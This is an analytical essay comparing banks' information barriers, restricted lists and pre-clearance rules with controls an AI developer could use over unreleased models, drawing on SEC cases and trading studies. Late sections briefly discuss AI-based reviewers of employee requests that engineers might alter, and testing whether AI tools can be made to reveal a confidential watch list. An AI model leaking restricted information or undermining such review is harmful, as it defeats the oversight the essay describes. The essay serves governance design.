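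Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million, made up of $138 million in profits, $28 million in interest and an $83 million penalty. Payments in a parallel criminal settlement counted toward part of this total. The bank fired both men, and the SEC fined Passi $250,000 and restricted him from working in the industry. Most of the money was meant for the sellers. According to NYU School of Law's *Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC*, a record of the case, the SEC ordered payments to harmed investors in June 2026.

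Euromoney thought regulators were overstating the settlement's importance. The total was about 1.8 times the profits, so a bank that thought regulators would catch it less than half the time could still have expected to profit, leaving aside damage to its reputation and the threat of prosecution. The SEC had already sanctioned Morgan Stanley in 2006 for failing to monitor trading in watch-list stocks over a four-year period, according to the Janney order.

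### Liability without proof of misuse

Employees at Morgan Stanley demonstrably misused confidential information. The SEC never proved that anyone at Janney or Virtu did, but it could still act because having bad controls is itself an offense.

If regulators always had to prove misuse, the firms that kept the poorest records would be the safest from punishment. If a Virtu trader had looked up customers' orders, a named login might have revealed it, but a shared login would have hidden it. Holding firms liable for weak controls removes this incentive to keep poor records. It also lets regulators require a firm to fix a gap when they find it, without waiting for someone to be harmed.

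The lawsuits are slow. Virtu closed its gap in April 2019, the SEC sued in September 2023, and the judgment came more than two years later. Inspections probably bring a faster benefit, since firms know that examiners can ask for evidence that their controls work.

Virtu objected that a temporary gap does not make a firm's policies unreasonable. That is fair when the firm closes the gap quickly, but less persuasive when it takes about eight months to fix a gap it knows about. A more serious problem is that the SEC sued despite what Virtu described as its voluntary disclosure, so other firms may decide to keep quiet. A regulator could reduce this risk by promising smaller penalties to firms that promptly report their own failures.

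Sidley said the SEC had arguably stretched Section 15(g), because in a 2011 case about customers' orders, the agency had alleged that traders actually used the information. But the SEC settled with Janney that same year without alleging this, so the stretch was modest.

The case for acting early is stronger at AI developers than at banks. Morgan Stanley could repay its profits, and the SEC could use the money to compensate the sellers. But no payment can undo the harm if an employee copies a model's weights or gets help designing a pathogen from a helpful-only version.

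### Controls that AI developers could copy

AI developers could avoid Virtu's problem by giving each user a separate login. The most likely equivalent of Virtu's generic passwords is a shared access key, which lets a whole team's programs send requests to a model. The developer could then tell from its logs that the team had used the model, but not who had made each request. Each key, including those for automated jobs, should therefore belong to a named person. Developers would also need to fix gaps much faster than Virtu, which took eight months, several times as long as the six weeks between Mythos Preview's internal release and its announcement.

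Someone also has to read the logs promptly, with enough context to understand them. Janney's supervisor lacked that context without the watch list. A hundred requests about flaws in a web browser might be routine for a security tester but alarming from someone in marketing, so the reviewer should see each user's approved purpose next to the requests. The reviewer should have to investigate anything suspicious within days. The department heads' chaperoning at Janney suggests that the reviewer should not report to the managers whose teams are under review.

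Developers should check public statements about internal access against the actual permissions. For example, before a company writes in a safety report that only authorized testers can use its helpful-only model, someone should compare the accounts that can reach the model with the list of authorized testers. Gesmer Updegrove's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* predicts that early enforcement over AI in trading will focus on "say-do" gaps of this kind.

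The legal risk from a false claim is hard to estimate. The SEC dropped its fraud claims against Virtu and its case against the software company SolarWinds, which had narrowed largely to a security statement on the company's website. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for Q4 2025* says the SolarWinds dismissal may signal SEC caution about statements outside investor filings. Private plaintiffs may be less cautious. In March 2025, a federal judge let Virtu's investors proceed with a proposed class action over its statements (Bloomberg Law, *Virtu Financial Investors Advance Suit Over Trading Data Access*, 2025). These cases rest on securities law, so they may offer little to someone who only uses a developer's products.

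Passi's case suggests paying special attention to employees who can bring in money by breaking the rules. At an AI developer, they might include a salesperson who tells a large customer about an unreleased model to win a contract, or an executive who demonstrates it to a potential investor. The company would benefit, so their managers might not ask many questions. Improper access is also harder to recognize because outsiders can have legitimate access to an unreleased model, as did the partners who received Mythos Preview for defensive security work.

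Morgan Stanley's written policy on approaching investors before a sale would have been a reasonable model if staff had followed it. It generally required the seller's consent and required staff to warn investors before sharing information that might be MNPI. A developer could similarly require its control room to approve each disclosure to an outsider and record who received it. This would not stop a private phone call, but if an unapproved customer knew about the model, investigators would have a list of the people who could have told that customer.

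### A duty modeled on Section 15(g)

Congress could write a similar law for AI developers that covers unreleased models instead of material nonpublic information. A developer would have to establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the company or anyone associated with it from misusing those models.

To establish policies, the developer would need specific rules about who may use each model and for what. The Janney order cites a 1999 case in which the SEC faulted J.P. Morgan Securities for leaving traders to decide whether they had received MNPI. A policy that left engineers to decide whether their own use of a model was proper would have the same weakness. To maintain the policies, the developer would need to revise them as the work changed. Janney began using analysts to help bankers find new business but never updated its manual to cover this. A developer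 could make the same mistake by letting a model run code on its servers under rules written for a chatbot. Enforcement would require evidence that someone had followed up on alerts and removed access when it was no longer needed.

The duty would also apply to the people in charge. In a 2001 case on the same list, the SEC sanctioned a broker-dealer whose owner regularly received MNPI and made all the trading decisions for an investment management company. By analogy, a developer that exempted its chief executive from logging could be breaking the law even if she never misused the model. Colleagues would then have a legal reason to object before she did anything worse, though this would not stop a chief executive determined to seize power.

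"Misuse" is the hardest word in Section 15(g) to apply to AI. The section covers only misuse that violates the securities laws, and courts have spent decades working out what those laws forbid. Nothing comparable exists for AI models. Most people would agree that an employee who uses an unreleased model to find software flaws and sell them to criminals is misusing it. They might disagree about an employee who uses it to pick stocks at the weekend, or a company that uses it to build products that compete with its customers'. Congress would have to settle these cases in the statute or give an agency the power to settle them.

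"Reasonably designed" would be vague too. In August 2024, almost 36 years after Congress created the original duty, lawyers for both sides in the Virtu case agreed that no earlier case directly applied, according to the National Law Review. *Virtu Financial Can't Cut Down SEC's Information Security Suit* (Scharf, 2024) reported that the judge wanted more evidence before deciding whether the firm's safeguards were reasonable. The case settled before he did. The SEC's orders against other firms describe many inadequate controls but give less guidance on which controls are enough.

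Courts can look to industry practice for guidance. Michael, Griswold and colleagues find in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* that standards for financial firms that give AI tools confidential data are still forming, with no agreed checklist. Relying on industry practice would be riskier with AI developers, because only a few companies build the most capable models. If none of them reviewed their access logs, a company that ignored its own could claim to be following normal practice.

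A law could avoid some of this by setting a few minimum requirements, such as named logins, a period for keeping logs and a deadline for reviewing alerts, and leaving the rest to the reasonableness standard. These requirements would not depend much on how the technology develops. The law would also need to give someone the power to inspect. SEC examiners contributed to the cases against both Janney and Virtu. Without inspections, a regulator would learn about a developer's shared access keys only if the company or a whistleblower reported them.

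## What trading records show about whether barriers hold

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often information barriers leak, because regulators can only sue over the failures they discover. Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls*, points out that passing on confidential information rarely leaves evidence, and that any witnesses probably took part in the wrongdoing. A bank's traders can also attribute suspicious trades to luck or skill. Economists have therefore tried to detect leaks from trading results. If a barrier holds, a bank's traders should do no better in the shares of the bank's own clients than in other shares.

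### Testing a barrier from outside

Imagine a bank that advises 200 companies on mergers over five years. While the bank is advising them, its traders beat the market by 3% in those companies' shares. Tuch would compare that return with three others. All the numbers here are invented:

| Trades | Return above the market (invented) |
|---|---|
| The bank, in clients' shares while advising them | 3.0% |
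| The bank, in all other shares | 0.1% |
| Similar banks, in the same clients' shares at the same time | 0.2% |
| The bank, in the same clients' shares before and after advising them | 0.1% |

A leak is the most likely explanation for the traders' returns on clients' shares. General skill doesn't explain them, because the traders barely beat the market in other shares. Nor were the clients' shares easy for everyone to profit from, since similar banks made almost nothing on them. Another possible explanation is that the bank tends to advise companies its traders already understand well. But that understanding should also have helped them before and after the advisory work, and the last row shows that it didn't. If the last figure had been 2.9%, expertise would have been a better explanation than a leak.

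Luck could also explain the 3% gap, because with only five clients, one surprise takeover could produce all of it. Researchers therefore need many events, and they calculate how often chance alone would produce such a gap.

Tuch wanted to make banks publish these returns, and to let regulators fine a bank that could not explain a gap. He conceded that the method can't show whether a barrier failed in any particular deal. It also works only where outsiders know the bank had confidential information. He expected banks to hire rival statisticians or manipulate the figures.

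### German banks and their borrowers

*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023) uses trading records to test, in unusual detail, whether information barriers hold at banks that lend to companies and also trade shares with their own money. Borrowers tell their lenders about financial trouble and planned takeovers, often before the public knows. European Union law lets a bank trade a borrower's shares if an effective barrier keeps the lending staff's inside information from the traders.

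The paper, revised in July 2026, combines two sets of confidential German records from 2012 to 2017. The central bank's records show which banks lent to which companies, and those of the market regulator, BaFin, show what every bank traded. The paper examines about 168 million trades by 47 banks around 39,994 corporate events, such as earnings reports and mergers. It counts a bank as having a lending relationship with a company if the bank was the company's largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of its loans.

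Banks' trades in these borrowers' shares outperformed their other trades by roughly 4.5 to 6.1% a year. This could reflect expertise, since a bank that lends to carmakers may understand the car industry. The study therefore focused on unscheduled news that moved the share price by more than 2%, such as profit warnings and special dividends. It classed a bank's trading as suspicious if the bank bought before good news or sold before bad news, and reversed the trade afterward.

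A trader who flipped coins would do this about 25% of the time. Banks without a lending relationship did it 25.8% of the time, so they had almost no ability to predict these events. For banks with a relationship, the probability was about six percentage points higher.

Haselmann and colleagues also found no significant sign of the advantage before a lending relationship began or after it ended, whereas expertise would be unlikely to disappear when a company changed lenders. When an event such as a merger involved a borrower and a second company to which the bank was not a main lender, the bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade suspiciously in the second company's shares. It had no such advantage around the second company's other news.

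The extra profit came to about €400,000 per relationship each quarter. These banks had 11 relationships on average, which implies about €4.4 million a quarter for the average bank. A stricter comparison, of the same bank trading the same company's shares with and without a relationship, gave an estimate twice as large but less certain. On shares of companies they had no relationship with, the banks roughly broke even or lost a little.

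How the information reached the traders is less clear, because the authors could not observe conversations inside the banks. They suspect that some of it came through risk managers, who can see information on both sides of the wall because regulators require them to monitor the whole bank's exposure. For example, a risk manager who knows that a borrower is about to announce good news might, without saying why, cut the limit of a trader who has bet against that borrower. The trader would then close the bet or guess the reason. The banks did tend to close bets against borrowers before good news and to sell borrowers' shares before bad news, but tips from loan officers would produce the same pattern.

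Some of the trading looked deliberately hidden. Banks built their suspicious positions in borrowers' shares through many small trades, and they showed no significant advantage before news that moved the price by more than 10%. Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions described in BaFin's annual reports for those years involved larger moves than that. Part of this has innocent explanations. Small trades disturb the market price less, and an advantage before very large price moves is harder to detect because such moves are rarer. But the banks traded the same company's shares differently after they became its main lender, which is harder to explain innocently.

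Other traders seem to have been wary too. When they dealt with a bank directly and knew its identity, they gave it worse prices on its borrowers' shares than it got on an anonymous exchange. The difference was a little over a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices.

### Leaks through loans and affiliated funds

American evidence on loans supports the same conclusion. When companies renegotiate their loans, the investment institutions that hold part of the debt receive confidential information. *Institutional stock trading on loan market information* (Ivashina and Sun, 2011) used SEC filings to identify institutions that had taken part in these talks. When the institutions later traded the borrower's stock, their trades outperformed both other managers' trades and trades in other stocks by about 5.4% a year. This is close to the German gap, although the two studies measure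 different things.

Information may also spread from a bank to the mutual funds in the same financial group. Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, found that after a bank made a loan, its affiliated funds bought far more of the borrower's stock than unaffiliated funds did. Their holdings in borrowers outperformed their holdings in similar companies by up to 1.6% a month. The pattern was largely confined to funds near the lending bank and was most common in young, small and poorly performing fund families. Massa and Rehman attribute it to informal channels such as personal acquaintance. The SEC's examiners were worried about the same kind of contact in 2012.

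*Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks* (Avci, Schipani and Seyhun, 2018) reports much larger profits. A bank can become a temporary insider when a company hires it as an adviser, and it must then report its trades in that company's stock to the SEC. The paper calculates from these reports that banks and other advisers beat the market by more than 25% on average, and that their profits on adverse information were above 40% from 2002 onward. These figures cover only advisers who had become legal insiders and traded anyway, so they are of little use for judging the typical bank. Beating the market is also weaker evidence of a leak than passing all three of Tuch's comparisons.

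### Two studies that found little or no leakage

Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, found little evidence that investment banks leaked information to their clients. They used records of trades at individual brokers to test whether clients profited from the banks' work on takeovers, share offerings and loans. The data covered the United States between 1997 and 2002, before many of the later rules on banks' conflicts of interest. They concluded that institutions were "reluctant to use inside information in traceable manners". The institutions may have avoided using inside information altogether, or used it only in ways that were hard to trace.

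More recent evidence comes from *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024), a study of about 20 million trades in the Israeli shekel between January 2019 and March 2024. Big banking groups often own both a dealer, which trades currency with customers, and investment funds. A barrier is supposed to separate the dealer from the funds, but no barrier separates the funds from each other.

The authors looked at days when a dealer made an exceptionally large trade, on the theory that it probably had valuable information. They then checked whether funds in the dealer's own group traded more than funds with no connection to it. They also ran the test in the other direction, from funds to dealers. They measured the changes in standard deviations, which express a change relative to how much a firm's trading normally varies from day to day. These were the results in the December 2024 version of their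 paper:

| Who made the large trade | Who might have learned of it | Barrier between them | Increase in trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Funds in the same group | Yes | None detected |
| Dealer | Funds that regularly trade with it | Different groups | 0.76 |
| Fund | Dealers in the same group | Yes | None detected |
| Fund | Dealers that regularly trade with it | Different groups | 0.18 |
| Fund | Other funds in the same group, using different dealers | No | 1.80 |

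The last row makes this the best evidence that barriers have some effect. Funds in the same group seem to share information freely when nothing stops them, so they probably don't lack interest in sharing across the barrier, even though no such sharing is visible. The comparison is imperfect, since a common strategy could also lead two funds in one group to trade on the same day.

The result is also less precise than it looks, because Lee and colleagues could not rule out an increase of up to 0.53 standard deviations among funds in the dealer's own group. That is about 70% of the increase among the dealer's regular customers, so a fairly large leak could have gone undetected. Their test for leaks from funds to dealers was more precise and ruled out any increase above 0.082, which is less than half the increase among regular trading partners.

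### Why the results differ

Lee and colleagues list eight earlier studies that found evidence of leaks, including Seyhun's 2008 study of securities firms, and only one that did not, by Griffin and his co-authors. None of these studies used data from after 2013. They also tested different things, so the count alone does not settle whether barriers hold.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies covered different routes by which information could leak. The American study that found little evidence of leaks covered mostly trading by banks' clients. The German study covered banks trading for themselves, and the shekel study covered dealers and funds. A bank could keep merger plans from its clients and customers' currency orders from its funds, and still trade on what borrowers had told its loan officers.

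Data quality explains some of the rest. Many older studies used quarterly reports of institutions' holdings, which can't show whether a fund bought a stock the day before an announcement or the day after. According to Haselmann and colleagues, Griffin and his co-authors thought their own detailed trading records cast doubt on such work. But the German study used individual trades and still found leaks, so coarse data can't be the whole explanation.

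Banking practices and rules also differ by country. German companies traditionally depend on one main bank, which therefore knows a lot about them, and Germany still allows banks to trade for their own profit. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States largely banned this for banks with insured deposits. *Asset Management within Commercial Banking Groups*, an international study of funds owned by banks, found that these funds performed poorly, but less so in the United States, where their performance was also unrelated to conflicts of interest with the parent bank's lending business.

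Lee and his co-authors suggest that timing also matters, since American post-crisis reforms were still taking effect between 2012 and 2017. Stricter American enforcement may well explain their own result, because every banking group in their sample was subject to it. It explains the German result less well, because European law governs how German banks use inside information about German companies.

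Some of the measured advantage may also be legal. A currency dealer learns about demand from its customers' orders. A lender may know a dozen facts about a company that are useful together but individually too minor to count as material nonpublic information. If a trader closes a bet because of a new risk limit and never learns the reason for the limit, it is unclear whether anyone has misused a secret. Statistical tests detect the profit in all these cases but can't distinguish it from illegal profit.

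Tests can also miss misuse. A trader with a tip can use a relative's account, or pass the tip to a friend at another bank, and his employer's trades will show no sign of it. Haselmann and his co-authors cite a 2024 study by Bittner and others that found signs that German banks in the same lending networks exchanged information about mergers. A test limited to leaks inside each bank would have missed this.

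### How well barriers work

Together, the studies suggest that barriers reduce leaks but do not end them. The German results are strong evidence that information leaked at banks with barriers, and the shekel results are reasonably strong evidence that a barrier can stop most of the sharing that would otherwise happen. The size of the reduction is unknown because nobody has compared the same bank with and without a barrier.

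The German figures can't supply that number either. If traders had no inside information, about 26% of their trading around surprise news would look suspicious by chance, and the actual figure for main lenders was about 32%. Even this small difference could mean that the barrier was failing, because the bank's loan officers probably knew nothing in advance about many of these events. If they knew about only one in ten, a six-point increase would mean that the traders were learning most of what the loan officers knew, but if they knew about nearly all of them, the barrier was stopping most of it.

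Information barriers are therefore a reasonable precedent for AI developers but a poor choice as the only defense, especially for the weights of a dangerous model, because a single leak could do irreversible harm.

The possible leak through risk managers would also have an equivalent at an AI developer. Suppose an unreleased model finds a serious flaw in a popular web browser, and the developer's security team tells all employees to stop using that browser. The order is sensible, but every employee can now guess what the model has found. The control room could make the order less revealing by combining it with routine security changes, if it was safe to wait for them.

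### The records an AI developer would need

A developer could run a similar test on the people who have early access to its models. It would ask whether they do better in their outside activities while they have a model that the public lacks. Take employees who earn money on the side by reporting software flaws to other companies, many of which pay rewards for them. The three comparisons would look like this:

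| Comparison at a bank | Equivalent at an AI developer | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's trades in other shares | The same employees' side income from work that the model can't help with | Outside income, by type and date |
| Other banks' trades in the same shares | Rewards earned by similar employees without access | Job, skills and access status of every employee in the test |
| The bank's trades in the same shares at other times | The same employees' rewards before they got access and after public release | Exact dates of access and release for each model version |

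If the employees' rewards jumped when they got access to the model, and outsiders caught up after its public release, the model would be the likely reason. Whether the employees had broken any rule would depend on what the developer allowed. The same design would work for leaks about launch dates, using employees' trades and bets instead of their rewards.

People who borrowed logins would distort the test because they would be counted as having no access. Many borrowers would make the two groups look alike, and the developer would wrongly conclude that nobody was benefiting. The developer should also keep test results for each version of the model, since a version that can't find software flaws can't give anyone an advantage in finding them.

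An AI developer would find outcomes harder to record than access. Every share trade has a price and a date, and German banks had to report theirs to BaFin. But no exchange records an engineer's weekend consulting or a rival product he is building at home. The developer would have to make staff declare this work, and people with something to hide would be the least likely to comply.

Finding a fair comparison group is also difficult. Managers tend to give early access to their best engineers, who might earn more on the side anyway. And if a developer gives nearly everyone the model on the same day, hardly anyone is left to compare them with. The developer could solve both problems by giving staff access in groups, in an order chosen by lottery, though this would hinder some research. A gap of a few days between groups would probably be too short to show much, but several weeks might be enough.

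Even then, a developer would have far less data than the German researchers, who analyzed nearly 1.9 million combinations of banks and events. A company with a few releases a year could perhaps detect a habit shared by hundreds of employees, but not a single engineer who sold information about one flaw. The test would be useless against the seizure of power that Davidson and his co-authors fear, because it would involve very few people and need to succeed only once.

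The developer has one advantage over the economists, who could not see what loan officers and traders told each other. If the test found a suspicious gap, investigators could check the logs, so they would need the statistics only to decide where to look.

Someone would still have to combine the records. The German central bank and BaFin each held half of the evidence for years, and according to Haselmann and his co-authors, no supervisor had linked the two. At an AI developer, the security team would probably hold the access logs, and the legal or personnel department would hold the declarations of outside income. The developer could replace the names with codes and give both sets of records to an outside auditor, which would protect employees' privacy and keep executives from removing themselves from the sample.

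## Restricted lists and pre-clearance

An information barrier can't stop bankers working on a merger from trading on what they know. Banks therefore also use restricted lists, watch lists and pre-clearance to control what their staff trade.

### Why the watch list is secret

The bank circulates its restricted list to staff because employees can't obey it without seeing it. The list can also stop brokers from recommending the securities on it to customers. A watch list usually bans nothing, and few people outside compliance see it.

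Under the 1991 NASD memo, any firm that does investment banking, research or arbitrage is expected to keep both a restricted list and a watch list in some form. The firm must record the date and time when a security joins or leaves the restricted list, since the same trade may be allowed in the morning and forbidden in the afternoon. It only needs to record the date for the watch list. The SEC's 2012 staff report also describes hybrid lists, which combine restrictions with surveillance.

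The watch list is secret because a trading ban can reveal a deal. Suppose a bank restricted trading in the chemicals company's target on the day the chemicals company asked for a takeover plan. Thousands of employees would see the ban, with no obvious reason for it. Many would guess that a deal was coming, and one of them might tell a friend. So the bank keeps the target on the watch list until the deal is public, and can then move it to the restricted list.

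Even an unannounced trading ban can alert outsiders to coming news. Companies sometimes forbid their own executives to trade while a merger or another big event is pending, and they do not disclose these bans. Guay, Kim and Tsui (2023), in *Determinants of Insider Trading Windows*, used data on 234,200 insider trades between 2012 and 2020 to infer bans from quarters in which a company's insiders traded unusually little. These quarters predicted later announcements of major agreements, acquisitions and changes of executives or directors. The companies' shares also returned about 1% more than otherwise expected over the following year. Some insiders may have held back on their own judgment rather than on orders, but an outsider who noticed could have profited either way.

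A bank can make its restricted list less revealing by also adding companies for routine reasons. According to the NASD memo, most firms barred employees from trading a stock for one to five days after publishing research on it. If those stocks are on the list, a name there might mean a merger or only a new research report.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether banks with barriers need restricted lists. Leonard Chazen argued that a barrier was enough, which would have been easier for banks with many lines of business. Lipton and Mazur, in *The Chinese Wall*, replied that ordinary investors expected more protection, and doubted that courts would accept a barrier alone as a defense. The German trading records give another reason to side with Lipton and Mazur, since a ban on trading can still prevent people from using information that gets through a barrier.

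### One trade, from request to broker statement

Suppose Daniel, who works in the bank's technology department, wants to buy 200 shares of the takeover target. He has read about the company in the newspaper and knows nothing about the deal. Under the bank's pre-clearance rule, he fills in a form with the stock, the number of shares and the account, and certifies that he has no material nonpublic information.

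The control room checks the stock against its lists and finds it on the watch list but not the restricted list. If compliance staff refuse the trade, Daniel may guess why. If they approve it and the merger makes him a quick profit, he will look like an insider trader and they will have to investigate him. They could refuse without giving a reason, which reveals less at a bank that often turns down trades for routine reasons.

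If they approve the trade, the approval expires soon, because Daniel might learn about the merger tomorrow or the control room might restrict the stock. Mayer Brown's *Investment Bank and Private Equity Sponsor Insider Trading Policies* (2026) examined 34 policies that large financial institutions had filed with the SEC. Of the 23 that gave a fixed period for approval, 14 set it at one business day or less, and only one set it at more than five.

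The bank later checks Daniel's trades. If he has an account at another brokerage, the bank must have that firm send it copies of his trade confirmations and statements. Compliance staff can then see whether he bought 2,000 shares instead of 200, bought after the approval expired, or bought something else without asking. Without these records, the bank would have to trust employees to request approval and follow its terms.

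Any trade in a listed security goes into an exception report, and compliance staff decide whether to investigate. The NASD memo tells them to consider the timing, whether the employee sold soon after buying, and whether the trade was larger than usual for that person. It also warns against dropping a case just because the employee works in a "non-sensitive" department, so Daniel's job in technology would not be enough reason to drop his.

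Employees sometimes break these rules. In 2022, SEC examiners reported that employees of some investment advisers had traded securities on the restricted list, bought into share offerings without the required approval, or failed to report trades, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding MNPI-Related Compliance Issues*. The summary does not indicate how common this was.

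An approval can also be wrong because the approver lacks information. In 2020, Andeavor settled SEC allegations that it had bought back its own shares while aware of MNPI. *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* (Honigsberg and Jackson, 2026) notes that the SEC faulted the process Andeavor used before the purchase to decide whether it had any such information. Banks can make a similar mistake when their lists are out of date. Financial Planning reported that some broker-dealers kept deals off their monitoring lists while they assessed whether the news was material, even though their bankers already had it. Daniel's request would have passed the check during that time.

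### What companies require now

Public companies also pre-clear insiders' trades in company shares. Wilson Sonsini's *Insider Trading Policies* (2025) surveyed 145 of Silicon Valley's largest public companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia. Most require at least some insiders to get approval before trading, even when the trading window is open. About 21% require this only of directors and officers. Others extend the rule to people who regularly see sensitive information, such as finance and legal staff.

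Most of these companies also close trading altogether around quarterly earnings, in what they call a blackout period. In 48% of the policies, the blackout begins two weeks before the quarter ends. Trading reopens one trading day after the earnings announcement at 56% of the companies and two trading days after at 39%. If a company closes trading two weeks before the quarter ends and publishes its earnings four weeks after it ends, the people covered can't trade for a little over six weeks in every 13.

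These rules are deliberately blunt. Honigsberg and Jackson explain that companies prefer fixed rules because they are easier to administer than a requirement that executives decide before every trade whether they have MNPI. However, the rules also stop many innocent trades.

Mayer Brown found that 94% of the policies filed by banks and private equity firms require officers to pre-clear trades, and 41% require all employees to do so. However, 79% apply the requirement only to the institution's own securities, and only 29% mention a restricted list. Banks probably keep their rules on other companies' shares in internal documents that they don't have to file, and Mayer Brown warns that it saw only the policies filed with the SEC. The figures therefore don't establish that most banks let staff trade clients' shares without asking, or that many have no restricted list despite the 1991 memo.

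Companies are still deciding which acts need approval. Goodwin's *Year Two of Filing Insider Trading Policies* (2026) lists gifts of shares and bets on prediction markets among the areas where practice is changing. A law firm quoted in Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* recommends extending blackouts and pre-clearance to prediction markets. Smith & Wesson, the gun maker, forbids any bet connected to the company. OpenAI bars only trades in which inside knowledge creates an unfair advantage, according to Intelligize. Its employees therefore have to decide whether their knowledge gives them such an advantage, a judgment that fixed rules are meant to avoid.

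### Do the rules change what insiders do?

*Corporate policies restricting trading by insiders* (Bettis, Coles and Lemmon, 2000) provides the standard evidence that blackout periods work. It surveyed companies about their policies and compared the answers with insiders' trades. More than 92% of the companies had some policy, and 78% had explicit blackout periods. Insiders bought and sold less during these periods.

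The gap between the stock's buying and selling prices was also about two basis points (0.02 percentage points) narrower during a blackout. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that the other party knows more than they do, so the narrower gap suggests that they were less worried about insiders. Insiders still made some trades during blackouts, but these were slightly less profitable than the trades they made when the company allowed trading.

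Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011), in *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, found that a blackout period alone no longer had much effect. They examined trades by directors, officers and other insiders at companies whose policies they could read. About 80% of the companies required insiders to get trades approved by the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. The average blackout lasted 48 days, and about 24% of all insider trades took place during one.

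They measured how well the insiders did over the 180 days after each trade, adjusting for risk:

| Insider trades | Average profit per day |
|---|---|
| At companies that did not require the lawyer's approval | 0.03% |
| At companies that did | −0.01% |
| Outside blackout periods | 0.02% |
| During blackout periods | 0.06% |
| During blackout periods, with the lawyer's approval | −0.01% |

The difference of 0.04 percentage points between the first two rows adds up to 7.2% over 180 days. For trades during blackouts, the lawyer's approval made a difference of 12.6%. Only trades the lawyer had not approved predicted whether the company's next earnings would surprise the market.

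The two studies disagree about blackouts, apparently because they cover different periods. When Jagolinzer and his co-authors looked at 1992 to 1997, the years Bettis and colleagues had studied, they got much the same result. They suggest that later regulation may have unintentionally weakened blackouts. Guay and colleagues describe a broader study by Lee and others, covering trades from 1986 to 2010, which also found that insiders profited from trading during restricted periods.

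Jagolinzer and his co-authors tested whether insiders at companies that require approval made smaller profits because those companies had more honest executives or fewer secrets to trade on. Companies with the approval rule had more private information for insiders to exploit, and the difference in profits remained in comparisons of similar companies. Insiders at companies with the rule also had not made unusually small profits in earlier years. This is good evidence that approval itself mattered, although a company that introduces the rule may also become stricter in other ways.

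The comparison also rests on few companies, because most did not publish their policies at the time. Guay and colleagues put the usable sample at roughly 200. If a fifth of those did not require approval, the comparison group was only about 40 companies. The study also examined only completed trades, so it can't show whether the lawyers refused bad requests or the executives stopped making them.

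### A list of model uses that need approval

An AI developer could keep a similar list of things that nobody may do with an unreleased model without approval. It should be short, because most work with a model is harmless and each entry will slow someone down. Three entries might be:

- searching for security flaws in software that the developer does not own
- changing the safeguards or system prompt of a model that colleagues use
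- doing any work for the employee's own profit or for someone outside the company

These entries cover acts regardless of motive, so engineers don't have to judge whether their own use is proper. An engineer who wants to test a web browser for flaws has to ask for approval, however good her reasons. Her request would name the browser, the model version, the people who will learn of any flaws and the date the work ends. The approver could check whether the browser's maker has agreed to the test and who will report the results to it.

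The approver should be someone outside the engineer's management chain. Passi's bank made money from his leaks, and an engineer's manager might likewise benefit from work that ought to stop. The developer's control room could handle most requests. A request from the chief executive would have to go to the board or to someone outside the company, because every employee ultimately works for her.

The study by Jagolinzer and his co-authors gives some reason to expect a named approver to work better than a posted ban. But the executives in that study knew they would have to report their trades publicly (the deadline is now two business days). An engineer who asks an unreleased model for investment advice faces no such requirement. The approver in the study was the company's general counsel, who usually reports to the chief executive, so the study didn't test whether the approver's independence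 matters.

The developer's restricted list, like the bank's, could itself give away secrets. If "designing new enzymes" appeared on the list in the same week as a new model, staff would guess what the model could do. The list that everyone sees should therefore use broad categories and stay the same from one model to the next. The control room could keep more specific concerns on a confidential watch list for the people who review the logs.

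The company would also have to ensure that its own AI tools could not access the watch list. *The AI Insider Problem*, guidance from the compliance consultancy ACA Group, recommends that financial firms test whether AI tools can retrieve restricted-list information or infer it from other sources. An AI developer's staff are probably better than most people at getting a model to reveal this information, so its control room would need to run the same test often.

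### A million requests a day

An employee makes far more requests to an AI model than trades in shares. Imagine a developer with 5,300 employees who each make 200 requests a day, or 1.06 million requests in all. If 0.1% of them need approval and each review takes ten minutes, the developer needs 22 full-time reviewers who do nothing else. All these numbers are assumptions, and the total depends heavily on how broadly the developer writes its list:

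| Share of requests that need approval | Reviews a day | Hours of review a day | Reviewers working eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 106 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1,060 | 177 | 22 |
| 1% | 10,600 | 1,767 | 221 |

If the same employees each made two share trades a month, the control room would have about 505 trades to check each working day. That is nearly half of the 1,060 requests in the middle row, but it would take far less work because each trade comes with a standard code for the security, which software can compare with a list almost instantly. If one trade in 20 needed ten minutes of human attention, staff would spend a total of about four hours a day on the checks.

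A request to a model has no such code. Whether "find the bug in this code" needs approval depends on who wrote the code and what the employee will do with the bug, and the request may mention neither. A reviewer would often have to read earlier requests or contact the employee, so a review may take longer than ten minutes.

The developer would also have to find the 1,060 requests among more than a million. It could rely on employees to submit them, but dishonest employees would not. It could instead use an automatic filter, but the filter would make mistakes. If it caught every request that needed approval but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the developer would need about 243 reviewers to check about 11,650 requests a day, more than 10,500 of them harmless.

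A developer could solve the staffing problem by having another AI model do the reviewing. But a person would still have to decide the difficult cases, and some of the engineers who can change safeguards might also be able to change the reviewing model.

Delay would be a problem even with enough reviewers. An investor can usually wait an hour for permission to buy shares, but an engineer who had to wait that long while fixing a program would soon look for a way around the rule. The delay would be worse for autonomous agents, which can make many requests during one task and would stop at each one that needed approval.

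### Approving projects instead of prompts

It would be more practical to approve a project once and give its members the permissions they need. Suppose the same developer has 300 projects that involve a listed use, and the control room spends four hours reviewing each one every quarter. That is 1,200 hours a quarter, or about 19 hours per working day, which two or three people could handle. Each project would also get a much closer review than a single prompt could get in ten minutes.

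ACA Group, a consultancy, recommends similar controls for the documents that financial firms put into AI tools. Firms would mark sensitive material, and the tool would block it or require approval before using it. ACA Group also advises that a tool never have wider access than the person using it. With rules like these, the control room makes most of its decisions when it sets permissions, before anyone writes a prompt.

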